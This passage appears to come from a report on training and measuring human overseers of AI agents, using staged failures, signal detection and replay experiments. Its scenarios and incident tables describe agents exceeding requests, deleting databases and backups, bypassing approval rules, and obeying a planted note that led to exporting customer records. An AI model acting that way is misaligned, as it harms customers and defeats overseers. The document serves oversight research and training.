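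When the first buggy code participants received contained a planted bug and they chose to edit it, they got it working without further help from the AI 92% of the time. But the course had warned them that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and failed tests showed them that this code was wrong. They were therefore practising diagnosis and repair after being alerted to the error, much like pilots who know that the next exercise is a stall. Many described a more careful attitude afterwards, but the study had no comparison group and did not later test whether they would catch a bug without the warning.

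The project does show that planting failures can take little work. The software produced different bugs in response to each student's request and discarded those that didn't work, so nobody had to write thousands of exercises by hand. The same approach could supply varied failures for training people who oversee agents, though a bug that a test catches immediately is much easier to stage than a plausible action with harmful consequences.

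In the other project, *AgentForge* (2026), 37 students practised roles in a team of coding agents, including reviewing code and running tests. They completed surveys before and after, but surveys can't show whether the students would have stopped a failing agent.

A search of arXiv, where researchers post many AI papers before publication, found no controlled study in which people practised on simulated agent failures and then oversaw a different agent. A journal or a company's internal records may contain one. For now, the evidence for this training comes from other fields and from the partial tests above.

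### What a theory of checking predicts

Without that study, we can still use theory to predict its results. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) considers what people still know months after practising with an AI assistant. The theory covers people who use an AI to judge whether evidence supports a claim and then receive a correct explanation from another source. For example, they might judge whether a trial of a sports drink in trained athletes shows that the drink helps people who rarely exercise. It doesn't, and the rule to learn is to check whether the people in the study are the people the claim is about.

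According to the theory, people learn such a rule mainly by trying to apply it themselves, and they learn much less by reading the explanation without first making the check. People check either because they can't complete the task otherwise, as when they must say which change to the trial would make the claim justified, or because they doubt the AI. Doubt matters only when checking is optional.

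The theory describes doubt with a simple formula. Suppose people hear that an assistant is right a share ρ₀ of the time, and then see *n* of its answers, of which *m* are right. Their estimate of its reliability is

(κρ₀ + *m*) / (κ + *n*)

where κ is the number of observed answers that the initial statement is worth to them. If κ is 10 and a company warns its overseers that an agent is right 80% of the time, they start with an estimate of 80%. After 40 correct runs, it has risen to 96%. Now suppose they also train on ten staged runs, five of which fail. Their estimate falls to 65% and recovers to 88% after 40 correct runs, but after 200 it has reached 97%. On these assumptions, the doubt created by one training session would be mostly gone within weeks, or within days for someone who approves 40 actions a day.

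Trattner simulated learners under different conditions and tested them 90 days later, without the assistant, on new claims.

| What people practised with | Claims they checked | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant they believed was always right | 16% | (baseline) |
| One that they had heard makes errors but that made none | 40% | 2.4 |
| One that made errors, as they had been told | 57% | 3.6 |
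| Any of these, with tasks that required checking | 100% | 5.8 |

These figures are typical values from 1,000 simulations based on the theory's assumptions, not measurements of real people, and the gains varied several-fold. But the order of the rows is a useful prediction. For agents, it suggests that staged failures are most valuable when trainees can't finish the exercise without inspecting the work. An exercise based on Grigorev's accident could require trainees to list the resources that the destroy command would delete, which they couldn't do from the agent's reassuring explanation alone. If the theory is right, they would learn as much from this when the agent was right as when it was wrong.

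The theory also predicts no gain on rules that people haven't practised, which fits the Berlin finding that people prepared only for the kind of failure they had seen. Overseers tested on a different agent should therefore improve where the same check applies, such as comparing a command with the list of things it will change, but should improve little where the new failure needs a different check.

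A rival explanation is that staged failures just make people cautious. In Trattner's simulation of this, accuracy fell by 9.8 points on claims that people should have accepted and rose by 4.3 points on each of the other kinds. These changes were about the same whether or not people had practised the relevant rule. If overseers trained on deletions began stopping sound runs of every kind, caution would be the better explanation.

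The theory is an uncertain guide to oversight for two reasons. It doesn't explain how people recognise which rule applies to a new case, which is where the airline pilots and the people who studied an AI's weak points went wrong. It also predicts people's judgement without the assistant, whereas an overseer keeps working with an agent that is usually right. After the agent has performed well for a month, the overseer might stop inspecting its commands despite remembering exactly how to do it.

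## What an AI incident simulation would need to contain

Organisations can already download or attend exercises about AI incidents. In most of them, participants discuss what a company or government should do, but don't have to notice that an agent is going wrong.

### The exercises that exist

In a *tabletop exercise*, a group talks through a scenario without operating real or simulated systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two on AI security incidents in 2024, with AI companies, federal agencies and foreign partners. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists their aims as examining how participants would respond and what information they could share. The second exercise also tested a draft playbook for working together on such incidents.

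In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs 60-minute role-plays. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes one in which a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while people are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. In IAPP's *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), teams at a conference for privacy professionals had three and a half hours to manage an unfolding incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in which participants played US agencies and foreign governments facing ambiguous reports that a leading AI laboratory had lost control of a system.

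The Australian government offers the most detailed instructions. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) is a guide for groups of three to five people. They spend half of a one-hour session on "injects", which are updates that raise the pressure. In one scenario, a chatbot misleads customers. If a participant offers to check the policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where to find it. The facilitator also steers the group away from discussing how the AI works.

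These exercises mostly train coordination and policy, which matter once an incident has begun. Brennen notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends that every organisation decide beforehand what to do with the system in the meantime. A tabletop exercise could reveal that an organisation has not made that decision. It might also have led Grigorev to ask where his backups were, but it would not have given him practice at questioning a destroy command that looked reasonable.

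The organisers report lessons for their plans and, in one case, an attendee's praise, but no measure of whether participants became better at handling incidents. The National AI Centre tells facilitators that its sessions are about "learning, not assessment". Hands-on training exists in at least one field, cybersecurity, where the company SimSpace sells scenarios that teach security staff to monitor AI systems and intervene in their work.

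### Designing practice for overseers

An exercise for overseers should resemble an ordinary morning's work more than a meeting. The research on other kinds of training suggests seven features.

| Feature | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| The tools and logs that overseers use at work | In medicine, physical realism added little; the simulation needs to demand the same decisions |
| Long stretches of sound work | People miss more failures when failures are rare |
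| No warning of when a failure will occur | Pilots who handled familiar emergencies well struggled with unexpected versions |
| Silent failures and misleading reports | Operators in Berlin checked only for the kind of failure they had met |
| Sound runs that look suspicious | Without them, trainees can succeed by stopping everything |
| A debriefing based on the log | People who debriefed did better afterwards |
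| Short sessions, repeated often | Care at Haydom improved after frequent practice but not after a one-day course |

Some of these features conflict. For example, a 15-minute session can't contain a long stretch of uneventful work. A company could solve this by placing a few staged runs each week in the queue of requests that overseers already handle, so that real work supplies the sound runs. The staged runs would use a copy of the system and invented data, and the software would tell overseers that a run was staged as soon as it ended. Overseers would need a rule to treat every run as real, because they might otherwise dismiss a real failure as practice. Longer scenarios would still need a scheduled session.

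Realistic logs are long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. If a designer cuts such a log to the ten relevant lines, trainees don't practice finding those lines, which is the hardest part of their job.

Public accounts of incidents rarely include enough detail to build a simulation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the system used, and that public reports usually omit sensitive items such as the agent's written reasoning. A company that has kept logs of its own near-misses therefore has better material than it could find in the news.

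Trainees also need time. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who recognised a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An exercise that rewards speed or visible activity could discourage the checking it is supposed to teach. Difficulty is also hard to predict. Participants fixed the silent defect in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another, so designers should try each scenario on a few colleagues first.

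Some oversight happens before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers set limits, plan the work with the agent, monitor it and review the results. Some sessions should therefore begin with the trainee choosing the agent's permissions, which then determine how much damage it can do.

### Choosing what goes wrong

Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents into 12 failure modes, based on what went wrong between people and the AI system. Some concern emotional dependence or confusion about whether one is talking to a machine. Six are especially useful for training people who oversee agents.

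| Failure mode | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond the request | 261 | Asked to find cheap eggs, OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen |
| Nobody notices the failure before it has effects | 152 | Lovable's agent reversed a login check, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw |
| People see the failure too late to stop it | 60 | A Cursor agent deleted a company's live database and backups in about nine seconds |
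| Authority extends beyond its original purpose | 44 | Amazon's Kiro inherited an engineer's access and bypassed a rule requiring two people's approval |
| An attempt to stop the agent fails | 42 | A telecoms company's software kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it |
| People can't see what the agent is doing or will do next | 38 | A trading agent held queued instructions that nobody saw until about $106,200 had gone |

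One incident can involve several failure modes, and the counts reflect what people reported, not how often each failure happens. They are also a poor guide to what training can fix. An overseer can't learn to interrupt a nine-second deletion, but could learn to inspect the agent's access beforehand. The reversed login check suits an exercise better because the evidence was in the code and there was time to test the code before publication.

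Mittal and colleagues used 163,487 Reddit posts to build another taxonomy, of 23 ways agents depart from what users expect. In their survey of experienced users, agents that kept running without making progress were among the failures encountered most often, while exposure of sensitive information was the failure that the fewest users had encountered. Everyday work already gives overseers practice with stuck agents, so a simulation would add more by staging a leak of sensitive information.

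### A worked scenario: the auditor's file

This invented scenario is based on an incident in Wang and colleagues' collection. Someone used a request that looked like routine administration to get a financial company's agent to export 45,000 customer records. The export required no approval, so the exercise adds an approval step at which the overseer can stop it.

It also uses a problem from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). An agent asks to send a file to an approved recipient. The request looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with data the user had told it not to share.

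In the exercise, an online shop uses an agent to match the month's refunds with payments from its bank account and send the totals to an outside auditor. The finance manager has told the agent to send only the totals and keep customer records inside the company. The trainee approves the agent's requests while answering emails from suppliers, so checking takes time away from other work. The trainee can open any file, read the log, pause the agent, cancel scheduled transfers and revoke the agent's access.

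| Time | What the agent or software does | What the trainee could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent posts a plan to match refunds, explain differences and send totals | The plan fits the instruction |
| 10:02 | It asks to read refund records, including bank details | It needs them for the matching |
| 10:06 | It reports 31 unmatched refunds and searches the month's correspondence for an explanation | The log lists every document it opens |
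| 10:08 | It reads a note, apparently from a payment company, asking for "supporting rows" with the totals | A new step appears in the plan, without an alert |
| 10:10 | It writes a file called "audit summary" | The file has 45,000 rows; last month's had 12 |
| 10:12 | It asks to schedule a transfer of the "monthly summary" to the auditor at 10:30 | The recipient is correct, but the file contains customers' bank details |
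| 10:16 | It asks to delete three refunds from the accounts | This looks alarming, but the accounts list each refund twice and the bank paid it once |
| 10:21 | It reports that the totals match and all checks have passed | The checks cover the arithmetic, not the contents of the file |
| 10:30 | A separate scheduling program sends the file | The list of scheduled transfers has included it since the trainee approved it |
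| 10:33 | The auditor's system confirms receipt of 45,000 records | This is the first sign that appears without anyone looking for it |

Trainees can prevent the leak until just before 10:30. A trainee who has approved the transfer still has 18 minutes to cancel it. Pausing the agent will not stop the transfer, because the scheduling program will send the file anyway. Trainees who assume that pausing the agent ends the incident can discover their mistake without harming real customers.

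The best response is to open the file at 10:12 and refuse the transfer. The trainee should then look for other copies and scheduled transfers, and keep the log and the note for the investigation. The trainee can also prevent the leak by cancelling at 10:25, after noticing the number of rows. If the file has already been sent, the trainee should ask the auditor to delete it without opening it, revoke the agent's access and tell the person responsible for data protection.

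A tempting mistake is to ask the agent whether the file is correct and accept its answer. In the exercise, the agent replies that the file is the monthly summary, which the trainee already believed. A trainee who has not compared the accounts with the bank's records and refuses to let the agent correct them would be raising a false alarm.

The scenario also needs a harmless version, in which the agent asks to send the auditor an unusually large file that contains totals for thousands of products but no customer data. A trainee who has learned to refuse large files instead of opening them will block this request. Hossain and colleagues similarly tested their monitoring software on matched pairs of safe and unsafe workflows.

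The debriefing would use the log to work through questions such as these:

- What did you think the file contained at 10:12, and why?
- What was the earliest evidence against that, and what might have led you to look at it?
- What did you expect the pause button to stop?
- Which worried you more, the transfer or the change to the accounts, and what did you check?
- Why did the agent copy the customer records?
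- Which check would have caught this failure and another with a different cause?
- What could the company change so that the next overseer doesn't have to catch it?

The categories used by Ezell and colleagues can keep the group from settling on a single cause when it discusses why the agent copied the records. They separate problems in the agent's design, problems in its surroundings and errors in how it handled a particular task. Here, the note was part of the surroundings, and treating it as an instruction was an error in handling the task. People who caught the failure should answer the questions too, since some of them may have caught it by luck.

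### Agents change faster than patients

What an overseer learns about an agent's weaknesses may be out of date within months, because the developer can replace the model or change what the agent is allowed to do. On school maths problems, for example, a newer language model had fewer patterns of error worth teaching than an older one. By contrast, a midwife who learned to free a baby's trapped shoulder in 2000 can still use the same manoeuvres.

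The overseer's job changes too. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which the share of Claude Code interactions where users delegated a task rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that organisations will have to reassess their training constantly as AI systems are updated.

Outdated training can do harm as well as waste time. Suppose overseers learn that an agent's explanations become vague when it has made a mistake. If the next version gives precise explanations even when it is wrong, those overseers may trust it more than untrained colleagues would. Pilots had a similar problem when their stall training taught the wrong priorities.

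Broad kinds of failure probably persist longer than particular errors. Wang and colleagues' incidents span 2016 to 2026, and all 12 modes occurred both when people were involved at every step and when the system acted largely alone. But people were involved at every step in about two-thirds of the incidents, and the researchers derived the modes from the whole collection, so it is not surprising that the modes fit both types. The modes are also very general. For example, agents will probably still exceed their instructions in five years, but an overseer can't use that knowledge to decide which file to open.

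Checks based on the task stay useful longer than checks based on the agent's habits. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, a researcher tested an agent's analysis of walking fruit flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, because that is how flies walk. If they don't, something is wrong, whichever agent did the work. Similarly, a file of monthly totals shouldn't have 45,000 rows.

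Even a durable check can miss errors. The same researcher explained that an agent could shift every label by one video frame and the plot would still look plausible.

A company should therefore review its scenarios whenever the agent, its permissions or the approval screen changes. It can keep the auditor scenario but rewrite the agent's messages in the current version's style and remove any clue that version no longer gives.

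### Specific failures or general habits

In Berlin, practice with one kind of failure did not prepare operators for another, but a general warning helped even less. A reasonable compromise is to teach a few checks, each tied to a consequence. Overseers would learn to open anything before it leaves the company, to list what a deletion will remove and confirm that a separate backup exists, and to find out what else the access permits before granting it. Opening the auditor's file would reveal the problem whether the cause was a malicious note, a misunderstood instruction or the wrong attachment. It would not reveal Lovable's reversed login check, which someone could find only by trying to log in as a person the system should refuse.

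Checking only the final result is particularly unreliable. The biology laboratory asked an agent to calculate the average speed of a group of flies. The agent used the speed of a single fly, which happened to be close enough to the true average for the answer to pass. The researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same method would give a wrong answer if the agent picked an unusually slow fly.

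The National Academies distinguish *procedural training*, which repeats a standard response, from *perturbation training*, which disrupts the task so that a team has to adapt. They list the choice between the two as an open question for teams that include AI. Training for overseers should probably use both. Pausing an agent, revoking its access and restoring a backup should follow a fixed procedure, because the steps are known and delay can be harmful. Noticing and diagnosing failures need varied practice, because the next failure may look different.

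Overseers also need to understand the work the agent does. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their own tasks without AI. Someone who has never reconciled accounts may not realise that deleting a duplicate refund is correct, and practising being careful won't teach them that.

### Would better software achieve more?

A sceptic could object that the auditor scenario trains people to compensate for a bad approval screen. The company could instead display the file's contents in the request, or block customer records from leaving at all.

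Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports this objection. They assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four approval screens, and each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
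| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the first screen and the last, and the volunteers had only two practice trials. They also approved slightly fewer sound requests, but by the standard calculation they got better at telling sound requests from unsafe ones. Most of the improvement came from the extra information. The further gain from reorganising that information could be chance, since the adjusted difference was a 7.9-point benefit but the interval ran from a 19.7-point benefit to a 3.8-point harm, all in percentage points. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them more reason to read the screen than an overseer who sees one unsafe request a year.

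Letting the monitor block actions itself had an even larger effect. The share of test runs in which one agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little loss of legitimate work.

Training also can't help people who never see an approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files.

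Asking for fewer approvals is a less certain remedy. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software experience as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on an AI model to review them, and a third wrote rules in advance for which types of action to allow, forbid or ask about.

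The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the group that wrote them blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that had to approve every action and 14.5 points less than the automated review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions when asked. Fewer prompts evidently did not make them more careful, although the three systems differed in too many ways to tell why.

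The timing of approvals also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found in an experiment with 48 people that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points shortened tasks by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. That result concerns efficiency and doesn't show that people caught more harmful actions.

Mitchell and colleagues accept part of the objection. Training is only one of six groups of measures in their inventory. The others are:

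- deliberate pauses that make people think before approving
- better choices about which actions need approval, and when
- monitoring of how well overseers are checking
- breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks
- roles that give overseers the right expertise and incentives

Mitchell and colleagues reply that better tools are necessary but not enough. Explanations can be wrong, and they help only people who still have the attention and skill to question them. A clearer screen does little for someone who is at the end of a long shift or doesn't understand the work. The argument is plausible, but the inventory draws on research into many kinds of automation, and they did not test which measures work best for agents.

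Automated checks also leave some decisions to people. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of violations. When its records were incomplete, it returned "unknown", and its strictest setting blocked those actions too. In a real company, someone would have to decide which blocked actions to release. The reorganised display did not help volunteers catch violations that depended on several linked steps. They approved seven of 30 whether they used it or the log.

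The objection is still right about priorities. If a company can say in advance that customer records must never leave, it should block their export before it trains anyone to catch it. A block works even when the overseer is tired or missed the course. Training is more useful for handling failures that nobody thought to forbid, deciding ambiguous cases and limiting the damage afterwards.

An exercise can also show where the software needs to change. If 15 of 20 trainees approve the auditor's file without opening it, the company should add the file's row count and a sample of its contents to the approval request before retraining them.

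## Measuring whether training improved oversight

Overseers who have done the auditor exercise may catch more failures just because they have become more suspicious. To find out whether they have also become better at telling failing runs from sound ones, a company has to measure that ability (discrimination) separately from how much evidence they need before they flag a run (the response threshold).

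### Telling discernment from suspicion

Signal detection theory can separate the two. Psychologists first used it to study perception, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that every run gives the overseer some impression of trouble. Failing runs give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds of run overlap, because some failures look normal and some successful runs look odd. The overseer intervenes when the impression passes a certain strength.

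Two formulas turn hits and false alarms into measures of discrimination (d′) and response threshold (c):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who can't tell failing runs from sound ones has a d′ of 0. A higher c means the person needs more evidence before intervening.

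| Invented example | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 8% | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| Trained | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Trained on a better course | 70% | 8% | 1.93 | 0.44 |

The course in the second row made people more suspicious but no more discerning. They catch more failures because they stop more of everything.

The percentage of correct decisions would not reveal this, because it changes with the share of test runs that are failing, even when the overseers are the same. If half of the runs were failing, the overseers in the second row would be right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the untrained group, and the course would look mildly useful. If one run in 50 were failing, they would be right 80% of the time, compared with 91% for the untrained group, and the course would look harmful.

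The distinction also affects what a company should do next. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty rises, so a remedy designed for a decline in their ability to tell faulty items from good ones would fail.

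An experiment with AI overseers shows how these measures work and how they can mislead. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check another AI's restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. When a recommendation came with a detailed account of how the AI had supposedly verified it, the overseers wrongly rejected 60% of correct recommendations, compared with 39% when there was no account. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but d′ did not fall, so the researchers concluded that the overseers had become more suspicious but no worse at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

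That conclusion depends on very few errors, because a few cases can change d′ substantially when hit rates are close to 100%. The overseers missed about four of 285 planted errors without the account and none with it. If they had still missed four with the account, d′ would have fallen by about half a point.

When the hit rate is exactly 100%, z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the rate. A common adjustment, described in the tutorial *Signal Detection*, would treat ten hits out of ten as nine. Another adds half a hit and one run, giving 10.5 out of 11. The resulting values of d′ differ by 0.4, nearly as much as the better course's whole benefit in the table. A good test is therefore hard enough that most people miss something.

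The formulas also assume that overseers' impressions of failing and sound runs follow bell curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that researchers can test this assumption with ratings, but not with yes-or-no decisions. If overseers rate from 1 to 6 how likely each run is to be failing, researchers can work out the hits and false alarms at five thresholds and check whether trained overseers do better at all of them.

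### When suspicion is worth paying for

A course that only makes people more suspicious can still be worthwhile. Suppose the overseers in the example monitor 5,000 runs, ten of which fail. Before training, they catch five failures and stop 399 sound runs. After the course in the second row, they catch seven failures and stop 998 sound runs, which is about 300 more false alarms for each extra failure caught.

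If a false alarm wastes two minutes, that comes to ten hours of work per failure. It would be a bargain if the failure were a deleted customer database, and a waste if it were a report that someone could redo in half an hour. In general, the extra suspicion pays for itself when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (rise in false alarm rate / rise in hit rate) × (sound runs / failing runs)

It is easy to forget that this trade-off depends on how often the recommendations are wrong. Chen and colleagues calculated that the detailed account would be worth its extra false alarms only if a missed error were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. But half of the recommendations in their study were wrong. If one in 500 had been wrong, the same change in detection and false alarm rates would have been worthwhile only if a missed error were about 7,500 times as harmful.

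Each false alarm may also do more harm as false alarms become more frequent. People who stop ten sound runs a day might start ignoring their own doubts, or ask the company to turn off the approval requests. The better course avoids this problem because it catches the same two extra failures without stopping any additional sound runs.

### Measuring each part of the task

An overseer can recognise a failure and still handle it badly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection but considers intervention separately, because intervening also depends on having the opportunity, ability and resources to act. Each of the four parts of the overseer's task therefore needs its own measure.

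| Part of the task | What to measure | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Time from the first available evidence to the first check or question about it | Leaving out people who never noticed |
| Diagnosing | Whether the overseer's written explanation names the actual fault | Accepting "something looked wrong" |
| Intervening | Damage with the intervention compared with damage without it | Counting every stop as a success |
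| Recovering | What is still lost, how long restoration took and whether anything harmful is still running | Stopping the clock when the agent stops |

Average detection times are especially easy to misread. Suppose four of ten untrained overseers notice a failure, after an average of three minutes, and eight of ten trained overseers notice it, after an average of five. The trained group's average is longer only because it includes people who would have noticed nothing without training, so it doesn't show that training slowed anyone down. A better measure is the share of overseers who noticed in time to prevent the damage, which in the auditor scenario means before 10:30.

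Having overseers explain their decisions in writing helps separate skill from luck. Chen and colleagues counted a correct rejection as a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. The overseer did this in 98% of correct rejections. A person who blocks the auditor's file because the recipient's name looks unfamiliar prevents that leak but would probably approve the next one.

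Researchers also have to decide what counts as a failure. One participant in the web-agent studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough". A test that counted that run as a failure would record a miss, even though the participant had noticed the problem and made a reasonable choice. Runs meant to count as failures should break an explicit instruction or cause damage nobody would accept.

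### Rerunning the agent without the intervention

To find out whether an intervention helped, we need to know what would have happened without it, because some agents recover from their own mistakes and some interventions make things worse. In *counterfactual replay*, we run the agent again from the same point, with and without the intervention, and compare the outcomes.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a test on this idea and published it in October 2026. AI agents did office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds and recalling products. The method works as follows:

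1. The software records every action the agent takes and every response it receives.
2. It restores the shop to its exact state before the chosen step, checking that each earlier action gives the same response as before.
3. It carries out the overseer's replacement action and lets the same agent continue alone, five times.
4. It returns to the same point, carries out the agent's original action and again lets the agent continue five times.
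5. The score is the share of successful runs with the replacement minus the share with the original action.

In one run, the agent was compensating a customer for late deliveries, and the email it had to send was missing or incomplete. Canale and Soulis asked 13 AI models to correct the run afterwards with a single action. Several rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with one out of five when it sent its own email again, a gain of 80 percentage points. Another model changed the amount of an earlier refund, and the agent then failed every time. It had succeeded three times out of five when left alone, so this correction scored −60.

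Without the comparison with the original action, an overseer would get credit for recoveries the agent makes just by trying again. When the researchers restarted failed runs at a random step and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time.

The researchers also tested five AI models as live supervisors. Each model watched 87 runs without being told which 62 were heading for failure. Before each irreversible action, the model could replace the action or let the agent proceed, but it could intervene only once per run.

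| AI supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Gain in success on failing runs | Sound runs in which it intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

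All five supervisors have nearly perfect hit rates, but their interventions rescued fewer than half of the failing runs, and the best supervisor achieved about one and a half times the gain of the worst. A company that counted only whether its overseers pressed stop could miss this kind of difference.

GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, was much better at explaining failures than at preventing them. When it saw the same 62 runs afterwards and knew they had failed, its corrections gained 45.2 points. During live runs, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear gap, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. The result is still a reason not to judge overseers by how well they explain a failure in the debriefing.

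### What changes when the overseer is a person

The software in *ReplayRCA* prompted each AI supervisor for a decision before every irreversible action, about 17 times in a typical run. The models had no other work and didn't get tired. A person may not even look at the request. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that people don't easily switch from quick, automatic judgement to careful analysis in the middle of a task. A test for people should therefore include the other work they normally do and last enough hours for their attention to drift.

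Time limits matter for the same reason. In the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants could use a browser freely, and many checked the agent's answer by doing the task themselves. The researchers think this may have hidden a difference between the two displays. Several participants said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

People can also do more than replace one action. They can ask questions, give new instructions, revoke access and intervene again if the agent goes wrong a second time. *ReplayRCA* prevented supervisors from sending the agent instructions so that they couldn't give it a complete plan. With human supervisors, the software would have to record and replay their messages too.

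Even then, if the agent continues alone in the replay, the replay leaves out what the person does next. For example, replaying Grigorev's agent from the moment he cancelled the first command would not show whether cancelling had helped, because the database was lost later, and that also depended on him fetching the archive containing the old state file. Replay can measure a single decision well, but to measure a whole incident, researchers need to compare outcomes across groups of people.

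When testing people, researchers should also score the harm avoided separately from the work completed. Canale and Soulis gave credit only when the agent finished its task correctly. Under that rule, an overseer who refuses the auditor's file and shuts the agent down would get no credit for preventing the leak, because the monthly totals are still unsent.

False alarms also did almost no harm in the simulated shop, which is unrealistic. The agent usually completed the task even after an intervention on a sound run, so the researchers deducted five points for each intervention. A company would have to replace that deduction with its own figure for the time its staff lose. It could use replay only on staged runs or on copies of its systems, since nobody can restore a customer's inbox to its state before an email arrived.

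### How many failures a study needs

Most of the studies of AI oversight so far have been too small to detect a moderate improvement. The number of failures that a study needs in each group is approximately

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the hit rates without and with training, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a rise from 50% to 70%, the answer is about 93 failures per group. For a rise from 50% to 60%, it is nearly 390.

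If one session in 500 fails, observing 93 failures per group would take 46,500 sessions per group. About 47 overseers, each handling five sessions a day, would need a 200-day working year to cover them. Researchers also couldn't reliably count misses, because a company learns about a missed failure only if someone discovers it later.

Planted failures solve both problems. The researchers know which runs are failing, and they can choose how many fail. With one planted failure in every 50 sessions, each group needs 4,650 sessions, which 47 overseers could complete in about a month.

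These figures assume that each failure is independent, but results from the same overseer tend to be alike, as do results from patients who share a doctor. Researchers therefore have to apply the same correction, multiplying the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of failures each overseer meets. If differences between overseers account for a fifth of the variation (ρ = 0.2), the requirements for each group are as follows.

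| Planted failures per overseer | Overseers per group | Sessions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 4,650 |
| 4 | 38 | 7,600 |
| 10 | 27 | 13,500 |

Testing each person more often reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point. With a ρ of 0.2, each group would need at least 19 people, however often they were tested.

If every overseer meets the same four planted failures, the study measures only how training affects performance on those four. Failures can vary in difficulty as much as the silent defects in the coding experiment did, so an unlucky choice of four could badly distort the result. Drawing each person's failures at random from a pool of several dozen would be safer.

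Errors within a session are not independent. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* that knowing about an agent's earlier errors improved predictions of its later ones in two collections of agent records. In one session, a coding agent looked for a script in the wrong place and later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. A study should count such a session as one failure, however many errors it contains.

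### A trial that could settle the question

The missing experiment would randomly assign people who already oversee agents at work to one of two half-day courses. Both groups would have the same instructors and learn the same checks, but one would practise on staged failures while the other read written accounts of those failures. This would separate the effect of simulation from that of teaching, which much of the medical evidence can't do.

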